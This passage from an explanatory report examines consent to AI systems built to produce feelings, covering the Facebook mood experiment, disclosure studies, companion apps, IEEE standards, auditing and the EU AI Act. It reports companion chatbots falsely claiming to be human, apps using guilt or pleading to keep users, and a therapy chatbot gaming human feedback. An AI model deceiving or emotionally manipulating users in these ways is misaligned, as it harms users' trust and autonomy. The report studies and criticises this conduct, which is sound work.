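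The best-known dispute about changing people's feelings without such consent involved a social network, years before companion chatbots became popular.

### The Facebook experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether emotions spread between people without direct interaction. The software hid some posts containing a positive word from one group of users and some containing a negative word from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on any given viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random. The hidden posts remained on friends' own pages.

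The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. When Facebook hid positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. These effects were tiny, ranging from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. People wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues argued in their paper that small effects add up on a network of Facebook's size, to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

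The Facebook experiment may not have changed how anybody felt. Two emotion researchers, writing in Good Authority's *Was the Facebook emotion experiment unethical?*, thought the paper's claim that people had caught emotions without being aware of it was overstated. People who see their friends complaining may feel freer to complain about things that were already bothering them.

### Agreement by terms of service

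Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users accept Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". But the policy didn't mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out in a complaint. Facebook replied that users consented by accepting the policy, whether or not it used that word (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*).

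The later wording allowed Facebook to use data for "internal operations", including research, but that wouldn't have helped much. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people in the United States, requires a description of foreseeable risks and discomforts, as MIT Technology Review (2014) noted. Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) concluded that clicking "Agree" on blanket terms doesn't meet that standard. Straub and Burton's *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* (2025) says ethics boards now take the same view.

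The Common Rule didn't bind Facebook, a private company. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), defended the decision to publish but worried that Facebook's practices might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook and the lead author apologised. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) observe in *Unexpected expectations* that the backlash had surprised the company, the lead author and the journal.

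The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and 32 colleagues defended the experiment in Nature, arguing that Facebook changes its algorithm all the time and that nobody knew this change would increase anyone's risk. Some earlier studies had suggested that friends' happy posts made people miserable. In passages quoted in Gizmodo's *Bioethicists Defend Facebook’s Controversial Mood Study*, they warned that outrage could drive such research into secrecy. They conceded that the researchers should have sought ethical review and told participants afterwards.

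In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) describes the "A/B illusion", the mistake of being more suspicious of a company that randomly gives users one of two versions of a product than of a company that gives everyone one of those versions without testing it. She is right to call this a mistake, because if a feed makes people sadder, it is much better to find out from a sample than to impose it on everyone and never check.

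But this shows only that the experiment was no worse than an untested launch, and users may not have agreed to the launch either. The experiment also selected posts for their emotional content, whereas Facebook said that it normally ranked them by how relevant and engaging users would find them. Many of the systems in this report have no such neutral baseline, because the ordinary product is already designed to produce a specific emotion.

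The small effect of Facebook's mood experiment is a good reason to doubt that it did much damage. But it doesn't answer the complaint about consent, because people can reasonably regard being denied the choice as a harm in itself, as Scientific American's *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?* argues.

### What each part of consent demands

To consent to a system that changes their feelings, users need to know roughly which feelings it is designed to produce, how it produces them, who benefits, and what other effects it might have, including attachment. For example, if a system comforts users partly so that they will renew their subscriptions for another year, they need to know that. They don't need to know the reward formula.

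Understanding is harder, because a person can follow every word of a warning such as "You may become attached to this program" and still misjudge how they will react. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) describes research in which middle-school pupils called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. A short trial would teach people more than a warning does, but by the end of it the program may already have begun to affect what they want.

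A free choice requires a tolerable alternative. People can easily turn down a horror game. Refusing is harder for a patient whose clinic offers either a chatbot or a nine-month wait, or for an employee whose manager expects everyone to use the company's cheerful wellbeing assistant. A developer can make refusal easier by offering the same service in a plain style, so that someone who wants help with an insurance claim doesn't have to accept affection to get it.

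Capacity means being able to understand a particular decision, weigh it and choose. It can vary by the hour, and the product itself can affect it. A user whom an AI companion has just talked through a panic attack may be easy to persuade to upgrade to the romantic version, but less able to weigh that decision. The company should wait to ask until the next day, when the user may be perfectly competent.

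Consent should be specific to the purpose of the feeling as well as the kind of feeling. A user who agrees to be cheered up after work hasn't agreed to be cheered up so that they will buy something. The strength and duration of the feeling matter too.

Withdrawing consent works less well for feelings than for most things. A user can close the app to stop any further influence, but can't undo the fear or affection it has already produced. If the feeling is attachment, leaving also hurts, so withdrawing is much easier in the first week than in the second year. The early choices therefore deserve the most care.

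### When researchers make people sad on purpose

Psychologists have had to solve a version of this problem because they often need participants to feel sad. The University of Oxford's *Negative mood induction in participants with or without a history of depression* (2023) sets out how the university's researchers may induce sadness, for instance with sad music or cards bearing statements such as "There are things about me that I don't like".

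| | Oxford's procedure | Facebook in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Target feeling | Researchers explain it beforehand | Users knew nothing about it |
| Time to decide | At least 24 hours | None |
| Screening | For current depression and suicidal thoughts | None reported |
| Stopping | At any point, without penalty | No way to opt out |
| Checking mood | Before, during and after | Word counts only |
| Explanation afterwards | Full debriefing | None |

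A researcher stays in the room, stops the procedure if the participant becomes too distressed, and asks explicitly at the end whether their mood has returned to normal. If it hasn't, the researcher can use cheerful statements and music, though according to Oxford, this is very rarely necessary. Debriefing almost always removes any remaining sadness.

Applying this whole procedure to consumer products would be excessive, since nobody should have to wait 24 hours for a breathing exercise. But the procedure covers a few minutes of mild sadness in screened adults, and some companion apps aim to produce much stronger feelings with almost none of these precautions. A reasonable rule would require more care as the target feeling becomes more unpleasant, more lasting or harder to leave.

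### If naming the feeling spoils it

One objection to telling users the target emotion is that the system may then fail to produce it. Announcing a surprise mostly spoils it, and someone who reads "the assistant will now make you feel special" may feel the opposite.

How much disclosure weakens the effect depends on the emotion. Audiences know that a horror film will frighten them, and it still does. Participants in the Oxford procedure know that the music is meant to make them sad. According to the procedure, people who don't want to get into a sad mood are unlikely to do so. This makes the technique less effective for a designer, but it also lets users who object avoid the emotion, which is the purpose of consent.

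Open-label placebos, dummy treatments that researchers openly describe as dummies, offer some evidence that a treatment can still have an effect when people know what it is. Spille, Fendel and colleagues (2023), in *Open-label placebos*, combined 13 comparisons in people who weren't patients and found an average benefit of 0.43 standard deviations in self-reported outcomes. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of those given the placebo did better than the average person without it. The wider review included studies of stress, sadness and test anxiety.

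People in such studies know which treatment they are getting, so some may report relief out of politeness. Guevarra, Moser and colleagues addressed this by recording the brain's electrical response to upsetting pictures (*Placebos without deception reduce self-report and neural measures of emotional distress*, 2020). A placebo that people knew was a placebo reduced both the distress they reported and the brain response associated with it, and politeness does not easily explain the change in brain response.

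In *Reducing Emotional Distress with Open-Label Placebos*, Schienle and Kogler (2024) had 183 people look at unpleasant pictures after swallowing a placebo in a prescribed way, swallowing one normally, imagining one, or learning to reinterpret what they saw. The four groups didn't differ in how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, their pulse, or their blood pressure. Since every group used some technique, the methods may all have worked equally well or not at all.

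All this makes it harder for the maker of a calming app to claim that secrecy is necessary. The app could explain that its voice is synthetic, that nobody is listening, and that the exercise is meant to slow the user's breathing and leave them calmer. It might work better with that explanation, since people would know what to expect. But the evidence doesn't cover every feeling. Placebo studies mostly test relief, which people want and which doesn't depend on believing that somebody loves them. Developers could test whether disclosure changes the effect by naming the target emotion to a random half of their users.

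### Ways to agree without spoiling the effect

One solution is for users to agree to a range of feelings without knowing when to expect each one. A storytelling app could warn that its stories may cause fear, sadness or disgust. This suits entertainment well, but the list could grow until it includes every feeling, and it would then be no better than Facebook's terms. Users would probably learn more from a list of feelings the app will never try to produce, such as guilt about leaving.

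A developer could give users more control through settings that let them fill in the blank that Dragut and colleagues used for their robot's target emotion. A user might choose sympathy but not flirtation, and ask for plain goodbyes. They would know which emotions the system was set to produce without knowing which sentences would produce them. Many people never open a settings menu, so the defaults matter a great deal, and the setting for intimate feelings should be off by default.

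A third approach is for the user to agree to be misled and get the explanation later. American research rules allow a version of this, letting certain harmless studies of adults skip full ethical review even if they involve deception, but only if the participant "authorizes the deception through a prospective agreement" (wording reproduced by the US Social Security Administration, SSA). An advisory committee to the US health department, HHS (2017), gives the example of restaurant customers who agree to a survey knowing that researchers will reveal some aspects of it only afterwards.

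The committee also gives examples of studies that don't qualify. In one, students try a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team, posing as a possible date, eventually rejects them. The students have agreed to some deception, but many would react with shame and humiliation, even after an explanation. In another, a nursing home plays music every night for two weeks to residents who have agreed. The committee considers this harmless but not brief, since a qualifying intervention lasts at most a few hours on a single day. A study that fails these tests needs closer review but isn't forbidden. An AI companion that staged a jealous quarrel would have trouble qualifying for the same reason as the dating study, and one that people use every night would not count as brief.

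The American Psychological Association's rules, as given in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, also bar psychologists from deceiving people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress. They require psychologists to explain any deception as early as feasible. A product with no planned end has no natural moment for that explanation, so agreeing to a surprise makes sense for a mystery game that lasts an evening but very little sense for an open-ended relationship.

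For a companion app, the most promising of these options is to offer settings and state the general aim openly at the start. If an app can produce affection only when users don't know it is trying to, they can't give informed consent to it.

### The IEEE committee's advice

A committee of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems wrote the affective computing chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017). Its recommendations represent the views of its members, not those of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Nudging means subtly changing what someone does, usually through their feelings, and the committee recommends that robots and other autonomous systems nudge only people who have opted in with explicit consent. Users should also be able to tell a nudge towards healthy eating from one that exploits them commercially. Children and other vulnerable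 people need extra protection where they can't give informed consent, or where consent "may not be a sufficient safeguard".

The opt-in rule is a clear improvement on terms of service, because silence no longer counts as agreement. The chapter is less convincing about intimate systems, which it says must avoid psychological manipulation "unless the user is made aware they are being manipulated in this way". Elsewhere it defines emotional manipulation as seizing control at the person's expense. Awareness does not seem enough to make that acceptable, since a guilt trip can work even on someone who recognizes it.

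The committee also thinks deception can be acceptable if it benefits the person deceived, and mentions care of children and older people. It asks the designer to justify the deception to an outside authority, and it wants users to opt in. A person with advanced dementia can't opt in to much, so where the committee thinks deception might be needed, users' protection would depend mostly on the outside authority. For emotional therapy, the committee allows a system to be opaque while running if responsible parties can inspect it.

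### When use creates the wish for more use

Someone who renews a companion subscription after a year is better informed than a new subscriber, because they know what the companion is like and how it affects their evenings. But in the British trials, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship, so part of the wish to renew may come from the product. A company that treats renewal as proof of consent may therefore be relying on an effect of its own system.

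The fact that an experience shaped a person's desires can't invalidate every later choice. Piano lessons make people want to play the piano, and falling in love changes what a person wants more than an app does. We don't usually consider a happily married couple's consent to being married void because the marriage produced it.

Whether a user has consented to an emotional change depends partly on whether they would have accepted it if they had seen it coming, and whether they are glad of it now. For example, two people might renew their subscriptions to an AI companion. The first says that the companion got her through a bad year and that she would do it again. The second says he no longer enjoys the conversations but can't face ending them. Both pay the company the same amount, but only the first person's renewal is good evidence of consent.

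Even the user's own answer isn't conclusive. If her AI companion has spent a year praising her choices, it may have influenced how she judges them, and we can't know how she would have judged them otherwise. Other evidence can help, such as whether she still sees her friends and whether she gives the same answer after two weeks without the companion.

### What renewal and an easy exit would repair

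People forget what they agreed to, and products change. Asking users to renew their consent every few months would partly address this. Someone who signed up for help with sleep may now be confiding in the app every night, and a renewal request gives them a chance to notice. It also gives users who already have doubts a convenient moment to leave.

Asking users to renew their consent won't do much for someone whose wishes have changed along with their use. If the requests came often, people would also start clicking through them without reading. A good renewal question would be rare and would come from the company on a plain screen, not from the AI companion in the middle of a conversation. It could show how many hours the person had used the app and how many they had originally planned. If they didn't answer, the app could switch to a less intimate setting rather than delete the companion,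 which would punish them for missing the question.

Users could also set limits at the start, before the product has had much effect on them. Someone who sets a limit of an hour a night in January may want to remove it in June. They should be able to, because they may have learned something since, but a day's delay before the limit ends would give the earlier decision some weight.

A company can make it easier to leave by removing the obstacles it created, such as the pleading and teasing replies that De Freitas and colleagues studied. This doesn't take away the sadness of leaving, and a user who is free to cancel may still feel unable to. Some people might find it easier to reduce the AI's warmth over several weeks and keep a copy of the conversations.

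Anyone who agrees to become attached to a commercial product should know beforehand that the owner can change it or shut it down, and how much notice they would get. Replika's users grieved when the company removed features they had come to rely on.

### Children

A young child can't give valid consent to a lasting change in their attachments. Bhat and Long report that children attribute feelings and relationships to AI even when they know it is "just a machine", and that toddlers show distress when a robot stops working. Parents can consent on a child's behalf, but they can judge a reading tutor's cheerfulness more easily than a long private conversation they never see.

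When the user is a child, the emotion a system is designed to produce should matter more than whether a parent has consented. A child can benefit from feeling proud of finishing a sum, and that pride is tied to something the child did. Systems should not be designed to make children feel romantic attachment or guilt about logging off, even if their parents consent.

Teenagers complicate the case for requiring parental consent. A sixteen-year-old who is gay and afraid of telling their parents may have good reasons to want a sympathetic conversation without their parents' approval. Requiring permission for every emotionally supportive reply would deny support to some of the young people who most need it. It makes more sense to allow ordinary support, forbid the most exploitative aims, and give young people a larger say as they get older.

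### Crisis, grief and dementia

Oxford's researchers exclude anyone who is currently suicidal from sad-mood studies, which is easy to defend because the study can go ahead without them. A support chatbot may exist to help people in distress, so it can't sensibly turn them away. In an emergency, it can try to calm someone without a consent form, much as a paramedic treats an unconscious patient. That permission covers only keeping the person safe and getting them to human help, not starting a subscription or a romance. Any longer arrangement can wait until the crisis has passed.

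Most bereaved people are competent adults, and it would be insulting to treat grief as incapacity. But a grieving person may want something in the first month that they wouldn't want in the twelfth, particularly if the product is a chatbot that imitates the person who died. Consenting in small steps therefore suits them better than agreeing to a yearly plan. Someone might want to hear the voice once and say something they never got to say, without wanting a message from it every morning. The dead person's wishes matter too, as do those of relatives who may find the imitation unbearable.

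Dementia doesn't remove decision-making capacity all at once. A woman who can no longer manage her money may still be able to say whether she likes a robot pet. When she can't weigh the decision, someone who knows her has to ask what she would have wanted and whether the robot is doing her good now. Pushing it away counts as a refusal even if her family agreed to it, and relaxing with it on her lap is a good reason to continue.

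A care home resident's pleasure in a robot may depend on believing that it is alive. Correcting her every afternoon would be unkind and probably useless, but that does not justify using her belief to keep her quiet so that the home can employ fewer people. A visitor can fairly ask whether the robot adds to her human company or replaces it.

### Letting adults choose attachment

Competent adults often take large emotional risks. They marry people their friends dislike, and they get dogs they will almost certainly outlive. Nobody makes them prove that the attachment will improve their mental health. A lonely adult who understands what a companion chatbot is and still wants to love one has a strong claim to the same freedom. Telling them to find a human partner isn't helpful if they have spent ten years trying.

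The comparison with a dog fails in one respect, because a company that can adjust an AI companion's behaviour has both a reason to deepen the user's attachment and the means to do it. The attachment may also harm other people. The IEEE committee wants designers of intimate systems to acknowledge publicly that these can disturb relationships between human partners, and it says that such systems shouldn't contribute to isolating their users.

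These are good reasons to restrict what companies do with an attachment, but weaker reasons to forbid adults from forming one. Someone who has agreed to love a chatbot hasn't agreed to let its owner double the price once leaving has become painful, or to have a companion that disparages their friends. A regulator could forbid both practices and still let users choose their companions.

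## What should be disclosed, and what disclosure does

Adults can knowingly choose a companion chatbot only if the company tells them enough about it. Most companies disclose only that the user is talking to AI. A company whose product is meant to produce a feeling could also disclose what that feeling is, who profits from it, that the system infers what users feel, and whose performances were used to train the system.

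| What to disclose | Who needs it most | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a machine | Anyone who might think otherwise | Before the first message, and whenever someone asks | A plain sentence, outside any role the chatbot is playing |
| It infers the user's feelings | Anyone who confides in it | Before it starts | A notice with an off switch, and a page listing what it has inferred |
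| The target emotion | Every user, and the carers of people who can't judge it for themselves | At sign-up and whenever it changes | The name of the feeling, plus any feelings the company rules out |
| Who profits from the feeling | Users who are about to pay | On the payment and renewal screens | One sentence connecting the feeling with the money |
| Whose performances trained it | Performers, their unions and interested users | At launch | Credits, with the terms on which people took part |

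Someone can know one of these facts and be badly wrong about another. In interviews reported in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), some people expected a chatbot to protect their data better because it seemed empathetic. One participant found it easier to share personal things because a computer program has no genuine empathy and so couldn't embarrass them. An AI label might encourage that person to share more, which makes it more important to explain what the company does with the information. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape* (2026), warns that the sensitive data in its users' conversations may be sold.

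Performers need to know which products used their recordings, because otherwise they can't tell whether a company kept to the agreement. Few users need performers' names before a first chat. Some performers won't want their names on a romantic companion, so the credits could give the number of performers, how the company recruited them and what it paid, and name only those who agree.

### A sample notice

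A company that makes an imaginary companion called Mara could show this before the first conversation:

> Mara is an AI program, not a person. It estimates your mood from your messages and tries to make you feel comforted and cared for. We make money when you renew your subscription, and people who feel close to Mara renew more often. Mara learned from recordings of paid actors. It will never try to make you feel guilty about leaving. You can turn off mood estimates and affection in Settings.

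The notice covers all five facts in about 70 words, but it doesn't tell users how likely they are to become attached, or whether Mara becomes more affectionate on nights when they seem lonely. It doesn't mention unintended side effects, such as the extra mistakes Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to be warm. The phrase "paid actors" doesn't reveal whether the actors signed away their recordings forever. The company could put all this on a longer page, though few people would read it.

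The words "cared for" are also a problem. They accurately describe the feeling the company wants to produce, but a lonely reader could easily take them as a promise that something cares.

### What an AI label changes

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested whether sympathy still works when people think it comes from a machine. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives. Either another participant or Bing Chat wrote a reply, and the researchers told the recipient, sometimes falsely, which had written it. In all, 456 people rated the replies. The averages below, on a seven-point scale, come from a reanalysis in cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course.

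| | Bing Chat wrote it | A person wrote it | Told it was AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| Found the reply accurate | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| Felt connected to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard by 0.57 points, but labeling a reply as AI made them feel less heard by 0.68. Wakslak told USC Marshall, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". When replies were honestly labeled, the chatbot did about as well as a person, although the people were untrained strangers. The AI label had a smaller effect on participants who felt positive about AI.

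An AI label reduced connection by about 0.9 points but perceived accuracy by only 0.3. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote the replies, but people found those attributed to a human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference for replies that focused on understanding the person's emotions, but it mattered for replies that emphasised sharing the feeling or caring about the person. Some participants were even willing to wait for a human to read what they had written, knowing they would get no reply.

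Labeling a reply as AI-generated mostly weakens the comfort that comes from believing somebody cares, and leaves much of the relief of getting an accurate reply. That is roughly what an honest disclosure should do. A company that hides the label to protect its product's effect is mainly protecting comfort that depends on users mistakenly believing somebody cares.

People can still feel close to a machine that is labelled as an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner for 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from real students or from ones a language model had invented. Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness afterwards from 4.17 to 3.72, and they wrote slightly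 shorter answers. But their closeness still rose by 1.03 points during the conversation, compared with 1.21 for people who thought they had a human partner.

Disclosure may not prevent a habit from forming either. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them one at random and told them which it was. Only people who had chosen AI rated its support above a human's. Yet five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, including those who had wanted a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI also shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

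### Disclosing the aim

People who already know they are talking to a machine learn nothing from an AI label, but they may learn a lot from being told the machine's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to win them over with facts and not reveal that goal. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label, plus a card that explained that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion and included its instructions.

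Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure and by 13.1 with the AI label. It rose by only 6.3 when people were also shown the chatbot's aim and instructions. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, which probably explains why the label didn't reduce the effect. Those who saw the instructions rated the chatbot about 5 points colder, though they weren't significantly angrier.

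This experiment is the best evidence so far for disclosing a system's purpose, but it concerned opinions, and the chatbot was instructed to avoid emotional appeals. Telling users that a system is meant to comfort them might weaken its effect much less, since people usually want to be comforted and the placebo studies suggest that advance notice doesn't always spoil an effect. The card also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, and the experiment can't separate the effect of revealing this from the effect of the rest of the disclosure.

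The wording of a disclosure probably matters a great deal. "We want you to feel at home" and "this chatbot's instructions are to make you feel loved so that you renew" could describe the same product. Companies have a reason to prefer the vaguer version. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of AI sales agents, cites earlier evidence that merely disclosing early on that a seller is AI reduces purchases. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures of purpose should be binding and auditable, because such disclosures depend on what the company chooses to report.

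### Do users need reminding?

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and added a kissing emoji. Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, responded in *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis* (2023). She argues that people react instinctively to anything resembling a face, so an emoji can make them feel empathy for something that feels nothing. We can hold a human manipulator to account, but not a chatbot. She wants designers to make chatbots noticeably different from humans, avoid emotive language, and remind users that they are talking to a bot. She proposes this norm for chatbots that are supposed to be informative, which leaves some room for fiction and perhaps for companion chatbots.

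Her argument supports removing emojis better than it supports reminders. She cites an experiment in which people paid more for tea and coffee when a photograph of eyes was displayed. Later research on this "watching eyes" effect has had mixed results, but if the effect is real, it occurs in people who know that a photograph can't see them, so a reminder wouldn't stop an instinct like that. Some of Bing Chat's replies in the study by Yin and colleagues ended with a heart or a flower. The researchers varied the source and the label, not the emojis, so their results don't show how much the emojis contributed.

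Some American states require chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they aren't human. Public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo think these reminders could be useless or harmful, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know what their companions are and become attached anyway. ELIZA's users could also respond emotionally to what they knew was a program. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding increases closeness, so a reminder might even strengthen the attachment. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its world.

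These reasons for caution come from an opinion paper and are not measurements of harm. On the other side, Karen Shen, a researcher quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), says chatbots are so convincing that some users don't know they aren't real, and her team thinks reminders within the chat could help. There seems to be no published trial of repeated reminders among people who use companions. The closest test is by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who kept a banner on screen throughout the chat. The banner had no detectable effect on warmth towards the chatbot, and they could rule out a change of more than about 5 points out of 100. But those conversations were about politics and lasted at most six rounds, so we can learn little from them about someone who talks to a companion every night.

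A reminder is more likely to be useful if it tells the user something they don't know, such as how long they have been talking. Reminders could also depend on what the system is doing. The tool in *AI Watchdog* (2026) monitors a conversation and, when its classifier detects a manipulative pattern, names the suspected pattern and prompts the user to reflect on it. That would interrupt people less often than a timer, though it would soon become annoying if the classifier misclassified ordinary kindness as manipulation. A standard message about not being human shouldn't interrupt someone describing suicidal thoughts. The app should focus on getting that person help, and can still answer truthfully if they ask what it is.

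### Companions that claim to be human

A chatbot's truthful answer to a direct question is much easier to defend than an unprompted reminder that it is an AI. In November 2026 Phillips asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. Pi replied that it was an AI. Of two chatbots on Nastia, one said it was "not quite human" and the other claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". One on Nomi said it definitely thought it was human, and one on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human and had been born human. On Character.AI, a time traveller said yes and an Oscar Wilde character insisted on being "quite human".

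These are single conversations, so they don't show how often each service gives false answers. They also differ in seriousness. Hardly anyone who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde believes that he is typing. The Nastia reply is worse because it wasn't part of an obvious fiction, and the question that followed could make a doubtful user feel silly for asking.

A chatbot playing a character can't reliably tell a playful question from a worried one. A company might object to the chatbot stepping out of its role, since users asked for a character and don't want the illusion broken, but one sentence would disrupt the story very little, and the character could then carry on.

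### What IEEE 7014-2024 asks of developers

IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, available since June 2024 under the number 7014-2024, sets out guidance and actions for developing, deploying and decommissioning systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. Its working group says it covers systems that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. Developers are meant to put human flourishing first and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

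Decommissioning a companion app would mean planning how much warning users get and what happens to their conversations. The working group's list of abilities doesn't include causing an emotion. The list clearly covers a companion that simulates affection, but it might not cover a program that selects frightening videos without recognising or expressing any emotion.

IEEE (2026) published an extension, IEEE 7014.1, in June with recommended practices for general-purpose AI products marketed as companions, empathic partners or assistants. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A hospital could insist on one when it buys a chatbot, but an individual subscriber lacks that bargaining power. "Human flourishing" is also hard to check, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether an app promotes it. They would more easily agree on whether an app that claims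 to aim at comfort actually does.

### Checking a claimed target emotion

Chavan and colleagues recommend certification and expert review of emotional AI. An auditor checking the claim that Mara aims at comfort and never at guilt would start with the company's records, including the instructions, the training reward and the figures that managers use to choose between versions. If training rewards long conversations, or if the company always releases the version that keeps the most subscribers, comfort isn't the only aim. A table of emotion scores like LUSTER's would be easy to check, but a reward based on users' clicks would reveal much less, because a model can learn many ways of earning them.

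The next step is to read conversations. *Selling in the Wild*, a sales study, offers a useful model. Reviewers who didn't know which seller they were judging read random samples of 2,000 conversations from each of two AI agents and 1,000 from human sellers. They also read every conversation that drew a complaint or set off an automatic monitor. Mara's reviewers could judge which feeling each reply seemed likely to produce, without knowing what the company claims. Their sample should include many goodbyes and cancellations, where pressure is most likely.

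Random samples can miss a system that treats a few users differently. An auditor could open pairs of ordinary accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether the user sounds lonely or is about to cancel. If the system guilt-trips only the lonely user, that is strong evidence against the company's claim. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) applies a similar idea to companion safety. The auditor should pay for the accounts anonymously so the company can't give them a gentler version.

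Finally, the auditor has to ask real users what they feel, because people in the robot study often misjudged the emotion the robot was aiming at. The auditor could randomly assign volunteers to Mara or to a plain version and ask about comfort, guilt and longing before and after. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual threshold, each group needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.4 needs 100 people per group, and one of 0.1 needs 1,600. But suppose Mara makes 2% of users feel much guiltier, by a full standard deviation, and doesn't affect the rest. The average then rises by only 0.02, and detecting it would take 40,000 people per group. The paired accounts could find the same problem with far fewer conversations.

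An app designed to comfort people may not comfort them, so an auditor should report the aim and the effect separately. The company could then state in its notice how many people in a trial felt comforted.

An audit covers only the version tested, and a single update can change how a model treats its users, so a yearly inspection would be too slow. *Selling in the Wild* monitored its agents every week and paused an agent on a site if more than 0.1% of its conversations contained an unauthorised offer, or if complaints exceeded three times their earlier rate. Mara's company could agree to a similar limit on replies that make users feel guilty for leaving.

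## What the law forbids, permits and leaves open

Mara's notice and audits would be mostly voluntary. The European Union, the United States and China all let companies design systems to make people feel something, but they restrict some systems that use manipulative techniques, infer emotions, act as companions, talk to children or make false claims. A companion app can be subject to several of these restrictions at once, while a simple calming app may be subject to none.

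### Manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a regulator has to establish all of the following:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
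3. The decision causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets these elements. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

The Commission interprets "technique" to include influence that people notice but can't resist, so the ban is broader than it would be under the philosophical view that manipulation must be hidden. The term also covers manipulation that nobody intended, such as when a model learns to game human feedback, as the therapy chatbot tested by Williams and colleagues did. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions.

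The distortion of behaviour must be substantial. Regulators normally consider the likely effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider the effect on one individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. That exception could matter a great deal for chatbots that adapt to each user.

Most emotional products will probably escape the ban because it requires significant harm. In the Commission's examples, the ban could cover a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. It would not cover another human-like app that is designed to keep users engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

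It may be hard to tell which of these a real product resembles. Even with evidence like the four-week British trial, a company could cite the trial's findings on emotional health while a regulator cited those on dependency.

The ban permits many beneficial uses. The Commission would allow a music service to choose songs that suit a listener's mood, and a language course to use subliminal techniques if learners understand and agree to them. It would even allow a therapy chatbot to use such techniques to help people stop smoking, because the temporary discomfort isn't significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

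### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the conditions of distorted behaviour and significant harm are also met, but a regulator doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission's examples include a system that simulates human emotions when interacting with a child, creating an unhealthy attachment and distorting the child's understanding of relationships.

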